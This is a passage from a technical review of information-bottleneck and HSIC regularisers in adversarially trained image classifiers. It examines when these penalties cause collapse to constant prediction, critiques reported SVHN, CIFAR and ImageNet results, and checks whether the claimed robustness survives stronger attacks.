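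According to these estimators, adversarially trained networks held less information about the input than ordinary ones. Adversarial training seems to compress features already, and a compression penalty encourages further compression.

### HSIC and its value at a constant representation

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, HSIC, is a common substitute that needs no probability densities. It uses kernels, which are functions that score how similar two items are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for identical items and close to 0 for distant ones. With X′ and Z′ as independent copies of X and Z, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, define it as

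$$\mathbb{E}[k_X(X,X')\,k_Z(Z,Z')] + \mathbb{E}[k_X(X,X')]\,\mathbb{E}[k_Z(Z,Z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{XZ}\big[\mathbb{E}_{X'}k_X(X,X')\;\mathbb{E}_{Z'}k_Z(Z,Z')\big]$$

For a batch of n images, they estimate it by

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Z H), \qquad H = \mathbf{I} - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix $K_X$ holds the similarity between the pixels of every pair of images, and $K_Z$ holds the similarity between their features. Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the average similarities. The estimate is large when images with similar pixels also have similar features.

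If every image has the same features, every entry of $K_Z$ is the same number κ. The three terms of the definition are then κ, κ and −2κ times the average of $k_X$, which add up to zero. The batch estimate is also exactly zero, because multiplying a matrix of identical entries by H gives zeros. The same calculation works with labels in place of images, so at a constant representation both HSIC(X,Z) and HSIC(Y,Z) are zero, their lowest possible value.

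A small made-up example shows what happens away from this point. The batch has four images, two from each of two classes. The input kernel is 1 for an image with itself, 0.6 for two different images of the same class and 0.4 for images of different classes. The label kernel is 1 within a class and 0 between classes. The network has one feature, and the feature kernel for a pair of images is the product of the feature's values on them.

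| Feature values for the four images | HSIC with input | HSIC with label |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Separates the classes: 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.356 | 0.889 |
| Separates images within each class: 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.178 | 0 |

A penalty on the input term alone is lowest for the constant feature and twice as high for the useful feature as for the useless one. The useful feature has the higher penalty because images of the same class look more alike here, so a feature that varies with the class also varies with the pixels. Subtracting a multiple of the label term can reverse this ranking.

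Estimates from small batches can also mislead. Suppose the feature kernel is so narrow that each image resembles only itself. With 100 images, ten from each class, the label term is 90/99², or 0.0092, even if the labels are random. The estimate can't distinguish features that predict the label from features that just differ for every image.

### The IB-RAR loss

IB-RAR, from Xu and colleagues, adds HSIC terms for the outputs $T_l$ of several layers to the adversarial cross-entropy:

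$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;+\; \alpha\sum_l \mathrm{HSIC}(X,T_l) \;-\; \beta\sum_l \mathrm{HSIC}(Y,T_l)$$

The first term trains the network to classify attacked images. The second penalises features that depend on the input, to remove noise and irrelevant detail. This also removes useful detail, so the third term rewards features that depend on the label.

The balance between α and β matters a great deal, and the paper gives it inconsistently. The text recommends α = 0.1β, but the values listed for the main experiments have α = 10β (α = 1.0 and β = 0.1 for VGG16, α = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and β = 5 × 10⁻⁵ for ResNet18). In the four-image example, the feature that separates the classes lowers the combined penalty only if α is below 2.5β. The penalty is therefore lower for that feature at the recommended ratio, but lower for the constant feature at the listed values.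 Xu and colleagues may have swapped the two numbers, but anyone reproducing the method should check.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether the input term uses clean or perturbed images. According to one passage, it uses clean images, and perturbed ones helped or made little difference under PGD but did worse under other attacks. A later explanation of a result assumes that the term uses perturbed images.

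Xu and colleagues chose the layers by training a separate VGG16 on CIFAR-10 for each block, without adversarial examples and with the HSIC terms applied to that block alone. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was below 0.1% for each of the first four convolutional blocks, 8.25% for the fifth, and 9.85% and 3.27% for the first two fully connected layers. Applying the terms to the fifth block and those two layers together gave 35.86%, compared with 25.61% for all layers. The useful layers varied with the network and dataset, but were usually near the end.

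IB-RAR also switches off the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label. Without this step, the VGG16's accuracy under PGD was 12.39% instead of 35.86%.

### How compression alone causes collapse

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. These networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images only:

| Loss | VGG16, clean | VGG16, PGD | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, PGD |
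|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.99% | 0.10% | 92.19% | 0.00% |
| With both HSIC terms | 92.03% | 12.39% | 93.32% | 3.85% |
| With the input term only | 41.69% | 0.16% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| With the label term only | 91.50% | 0.06% | 92.75% | 0.00% |

With only the input term, the ResNet18's results match constant prediction. A constant output has a cross-entropy of 2.303 and no penalty, so its total loss is lower whenever the penalty on useful features exceeds the reduction in cross-entropy they provide. The VGG16 still distinguished some classes, though it lost more than half its accuracy. Training included no attack, so the regulariser alone must have caused both failures.

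The label term changes which features the penalty favours, but it doesn't push a network out of an exactly constant state, because the term is at its minimum there and its gradient with respect to the features is zero. In the example, shrinking the useful feature to a size s multiplies both HSIC values by s². The gradient that enlarges the feature is therefore proportional to s and very weak when the feature is small, unlike the gradient of the clean cross-entropy in TRADES.

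Wang and colleagues proved a result that supports this. Their method, HBaR, uses the same HSIC terms as IB-RAR but applies them to every layer. Their Theorem 1 shows that, for two classes and suitable kernels, HSIC(X,Z) at any layer is at least a positive constant times the variance of the network's output. A small HSIC(X,Z) therefore forces the output to vary little between images. They argue that this contributes to robustness, since an output that hardly varies is hard to change. But if the variance falls to zero, the network gives the same output for every image, and they cite this as the reason for including the label term.

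A second theorem bounds how much an attack can change the output on average, assuming normally distributed inputs and a small budget. A constant classifier satisfies that bound too. The bound also grows with the number of input values, so a network would need a very small HSIC for the guarantee to be useful.

Collapse also occurs with another version of the bottleneck. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a conditional entropy bottleneck, which penalises only the information about the image that the label doesn't account for. They trained without adversarial examples, using ten random seeds per setting. Some runs, mainly those with the strongest regularisation, fell to chance accuracy, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

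In theory this shouldn't happen, because this version doesn't penalise features that encode only the label. A constant representation is therefore never the best solution if the image determines the label. Training must have failed to find the better solution, as in Shaeiri and colleagues' MNIST runs.

### The SVHN runs

The main evidence that an information regulariser can help training converge comes from an appendix to the IB-RAR paper. Xu and colleagues trained four VGG16 networks on SVHN:

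| Training method | HSIC terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MART | None | Accuracy kept returning to 19.587% until training ended |
| MART | First epoch only | Training converged |
| PGD | None | Accuracy stayed at 19.587% for about 30 epochs, then rose normally |
| PGD | Yes | Accuracy reached 19.587% early on, but rose above it much sooner |

The first network's accuracy would reach 19.587%, which matches the share of the most common digit, then drop below it and return a few epochs later. In the third run, clean and attacked accuracy were both stuck at this value, which is further evidence that the network was predicting the same digit for every input. Xu and colleagues call this an "under-fitting obstacle".

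The second run is the most interesting because one epoch with the HSIC terms was enough. This suggests that the terms helped at the start of training and were unnecessary once the network had learned something about the digits. Budget warm-up has a similar effect.

The label term may help in two ways. If it uses clean images, as one passage indicates, it provides a signal about the class that the attack can't weaken. It also acts on each layer directly, so a layer can receive a gradient even if a later dead layer blocks the gradient from the classification loss. Neither explanation has been tested directly. If the benefit comes from the clean signal, an epoch of ordinary training might have worked just as well. Dong and colleagues got training started without any information term by shifting gradually from clean to attacked images, but Xu and colleagues don't report a comparison with starting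 on clean images.

These runs provide only limited evidence. The appendix shows one network per condition on a single dataset and doesn't report how many seeds succeeded or failed. The plain PGD run eventually recovered without help, and the time this takes may vary a lot by chance, so a second run might well have escaped after five epochs or not at all. Xu and colleagues also write that tuning the learning rate or batch size, or training for a few more epochs, solves the MART problem. They used the information loss instead to keep the other settings the same.

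It is also unclear which loss the successful MART run used. The figure's caption describes the run as MART training, but the text says that the network used "the CE loss function as usual" after the first epoch. If that means plain cross-entropy rather than MART's loss, the two MART runs differed in more than the HSIC terms.

The training settings probably contributed to the failures. Xu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 throughout, 20 times the value in Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Strong weight decay pulls weights towards zero, where the network's output is constant. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell by a factor of five every 20 epochs, so the plain PGD network escaped only after the first drop.

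MART does not generally fail on SVHN. *InfoAT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used it to train a ResNet18 that reached 92.76% accuracy on clean images. That network had skip connections and less weight decay.

On CIFAR-10, the IB-RAR paper reports only small gains over training that already worked. With PGD training, the full method raised a VGG16's accuracy under PGD from 42.45% to 45.09% and a ResNet18's from 45.21% to 45.55%, averaged over three runs. A wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 gained more, from 9.74% to 16.60%, but it reached only about 40% on clean images, so it was poorly trained to begin with. The experiments don't include a plain run that failed on either dataset, so they can't show whether the method prevents collapse there.

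### Other methods and what they tested

Four other methods use information measures, but their experiments mostly concern the robustness of finished networks.

| Method | What it adds | When it acts | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBaR | HSIC with input and label, at every layer | Throughout training | Final accuracy and robustness |
| InfoAT | Output entropy, in place of mutual information | Throughout training | Final accuracy and robustness |
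| Maximum-entropy regularisation | A reward for high output entropy | Throughout training | Final results, and the TRADES similarity term at each epoch |
| MIMIR | HSIC between perturbed images and their features | Pre-training | Final results, including one case of catastrophic overfitting |

HBaR can be used with plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART, and Wang and colleagues report that it improves robustness with all three on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It calculates the HSIC terms from clean images even when the classification loss uses attacked ones, so, like IB-RAR, it might give a stalled network a training signal that doesn't depend on the attack. However, Wang and colleagues make claims about accuracy and robustness, not about whether HBaR helps a network escape constant prediction.

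### Entropy as a substitute for information

InfoAT starts from the observation that images are easier to attack when the network's features hold more information about them. It gives these images more weight, using the entropy H of the output probabilities in place of mutual information:

$$-\ln p_y(x') \;+\; \lambda\, H(p(x))\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \beta\, H(p(x'))$$

The second term is a similarity penalty that has more weight when the network's prediction for the clean image is uncertain. The third rewards uncertain predictions for the perturbed image. The main experiments used λ = 2.5 and β = 0.2.

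The argument for this substitution has a gap. *InfoAT* derives entropy as a lower bound on mutual information by assuming that no uncertainty about the prediction remains once the image is known. But the entropy of the output probabilities for a single image is exactly that uncertainty, so it is better seen as a measure of how unsure the network is.

The choice of measure made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the best result under 20-step PGD was 57.76% with a neural estimator of mutual information and 57.95% with entropy. The neural estimator gave every image in a batch the same weight, so the comparison doesn't show which measure is better at picking out vulnerable images.

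InfoAT probably doesn't prevent constant prediction. Its classification loss uses the perturbed image, and in the one-weight model both added terms have zero slope at θ = 0, so training gets stuck at the same budget as plain adversarial training, ε = 1. The reported experiments can't test this for a deep network because none of the baselines failed. On SVHN, plain training, TRADES, MART and InfoAT all reached between 89% and 93% accuracy on clean images.

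In maximum-entropy regularisation, Wu and colleagues reward high-entropy outputs by subtracting the entropy of the clean output from the TRADES loss. The risk of constant prediction is smaller than it looks, because at a uniform output the entropy has zero slope and the clean cross-entropy still pushes the network away from it.

The reward makes a training log harder to read. Wu and colleagues gave it a weight of 1. With ten classes, a uniform output then has a total loss of 2.303 − 2.303 = 0, the same as a perfect and fully confident classifier. Without the similarity term, the total is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of about 48% and splits the rest evenly, so this loss encourages modest confidence. Only the separate cross-entropy and accuracy can show whether the network has collapsed.

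Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring convergence. At every epoch, they calculated the TRADES similarity term on a thousand training images and found it lower with the entropy reward than without it. They take this as a sign of easier optimisation, but flatter outputs would lower the term even if optimisation were no easier. For example, if an attack moves the margin between two classes from 2 to −1, the KL divergence is 0.83. Halving the network's scores changes the margins to 1 and −0.5 and lowers the divergence to 0.26, without changing either predicted class.

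The reward improved final robustness only when the similarity term was also given a larger weight. With that weight at 9, adding the reward lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 48.53% to 47.82%. Raising the weight to 21 while keeping the reward increased AutoAttack accuracy to 49.04%, with clean accuracy 1.8 points higher than that of TRADES with a weight of 9. Every run began with a five-epoch warm-up to cope with large batches, and the warm-up may also have prevented early failures in the runs without the reward.

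### Information about perturbed images in pre-training

MIMIR is the most recent of these methods, with a revised paper from December 2025. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, designed it for vision transformers, which are hard to train adversarially from scratch. It first trains the transformer without labels. The program perturbs an image, hides 75% of its patches and gives the rest to the transformer, which turns them into features z. A second, smaller network has to reconstruct the clean image from these features. The loss is

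$$\|x - x_{\text{rec}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(x+\delta,\, z)$$

The perturbation δ maximises the reconstruction error. After 800 epochs, the smaller network is discarded. The transformer then gets a new output layer and goes through ordinary adversarial training.

With no label term, the reconstruction error prevents compression from going too far. If z were constant, the best possible reconstruction would be the average image for every input, and the error would be large.

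The theory behind the penalty doesn't rule out collapse by itself. It gives a lower bound on the information in z, based on how often a classifier assigns different labels to the perturbed image and its reconstruction. With ten equally common predictions, the bound reaches zero when the labels differ 90% of the time. A constant z gives the same rate, because every reconstruction then gets the same label. Another part of the argument assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image, although the attack computes it from the image.

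A small transformer on CIFAR-10 did best with a very small penalty, reaching 47.60% accuracy under PGD with λ = 10⁻⁵. At λ = 10⁻³, its accuracy under PGD fell to 43.17% and its clean accuracy fell from 76.30% to 69.63%. With a different estimator of mutual information, the larger λ did much less harm, and accuracy under PGD was 46.11%. A penalty that suits one estimator may therefore be too strong for another.

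An ablation on ImageNet contains the only clear training failure in these results. All networks used the same architecture, ViT-S, and 100 epochs of adversarial training after any pre-training:

| Pre-training | Attack steps in later training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 66.02% | 31.40% |
| Reconstruction from clean images | 1 | 69.98% | 35.64% |
| Reconstruction from perturbed images | 1 | 68.24% | 19.32% |
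| Reconstruction from perturbed images | 2 | 69.96% | 36.90% |
| MIMIR | 1 | 71.02% | 37.22% |
| MIMIR | 2 | 70.78% | 38.16% |

The third network suffered catastrophic overfitting, while the one with MIMIR's penalty did not. The penalty may not be the reason, because catastrophic overfitting can depend on chance and each network was trained only once. With two attack steps, neither network failed, and the penalty raised final robustness by 1.3 points. That gain is probably real, since three repeated runs of MIMIR on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.08 points under PGD, but it doesn't show that the penalty prevents collapse.

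Most of MIMIR's advantage over training from scratch seems to come from pre-training in general. On CIFAR-10, MIMIR raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ViT-S to 53.18%, from 26.17% with training from scratch. The network trained from scratch still reached 75.36% on clean images, so it was weak but had not collapsed to giving the same output for every image.

MIMIR penalises information about perturbed images, whereas InfoAT was designed to reward it. Both report better robustness. These results may not conflict, because the entropy that InfoAT rewards does not measure what the features reveal about the image.

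### Results under stronger attacks

An information regulariser can make a network look robust by making its gradients less useful to an attacker. Korshunova and colleagues found strong signs of this in bottleneck networks trained without adversarial examples. On MNIST, some of these networks scored above 10% under FGSM at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough that no classifier should beat guessing. At a budget of 0.2, repeating PGD from more random starting points reduced accuracy to zero.

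On CIFAR-10, even some networks with no regularisation were more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under 20-step PGD, but these unregularised networks had zero accuracy under a stronger set of attacks. The best bottleneck network kept 15.8% accuracy under the stronger attacks, and results varied widely between seeds.

A bottleneck limits how much information the learned features hold, but it doesn't ensure that they hold the robust information. Korshunova and colleagues tested this on data with two features. The sign of the first always matches the label and usually takes a large perturbation to flip. The second matches it 90% of the time and is easy to flip. One bit from the first feature would be enough to predict the label, but the bottleneck classifier also relied on the second, and a simple attack on that feature lowered its accuracy.

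IB-RAR without adversarial training shows a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues designed an adaptive attack, one that takes the defence into account, by running PGD on the full IB-RAR loss. With ten steps, it cut the VGG16's accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38%. With 100 steps, accuracy was higher, at 22.64%, although a longer attack should do at least as much damage. The attack was evidently unreliable, and the true robustness may be below 15.38%.

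With adversarial training, a network using IB-RAR had 45.60% accuracy under 100 steps of the adaptive attack and 44.60% under 100 steps of ordinary PGD, so the adaptive attack was the weaker of the two. Plain adversarial training scored 42.01% under ordinary PGD, about 2.6 points less than with IB-RAR. The IB-RAR paper doesn't include AutoAttack results, and at least one of its other attacks barely worked. The Carlini–Wagner attack lowered a ResNet18's accuracy only from 75.05% to 74.09%.

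On CIFAR-10, InfoAT's ResNet18 beat TRADES by 4.0 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 0.08 points under AutoAttack (49.67% against 49.59%). The advantage on SVHN was 0.55 points. InfoAT's own adaptive attack was weaker than 100-step PGD, so it provides little further evidence of robustness.

*InfoAT* also argues that its gradients are reliable because strong attacks succeed more often than weak ones and the loss surface looks smooth. Such checks can miss unreliable gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence based on random noise that passes a common list of five checks, even though it appears robust because its gradients are unhelpful to attackers. For randomised defences, the paper recommends attacks that average the gradient over many random draws. This recommendation applies to bottleneck networks that sample their features,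 but not to InfoAT, whose output is deterministic.
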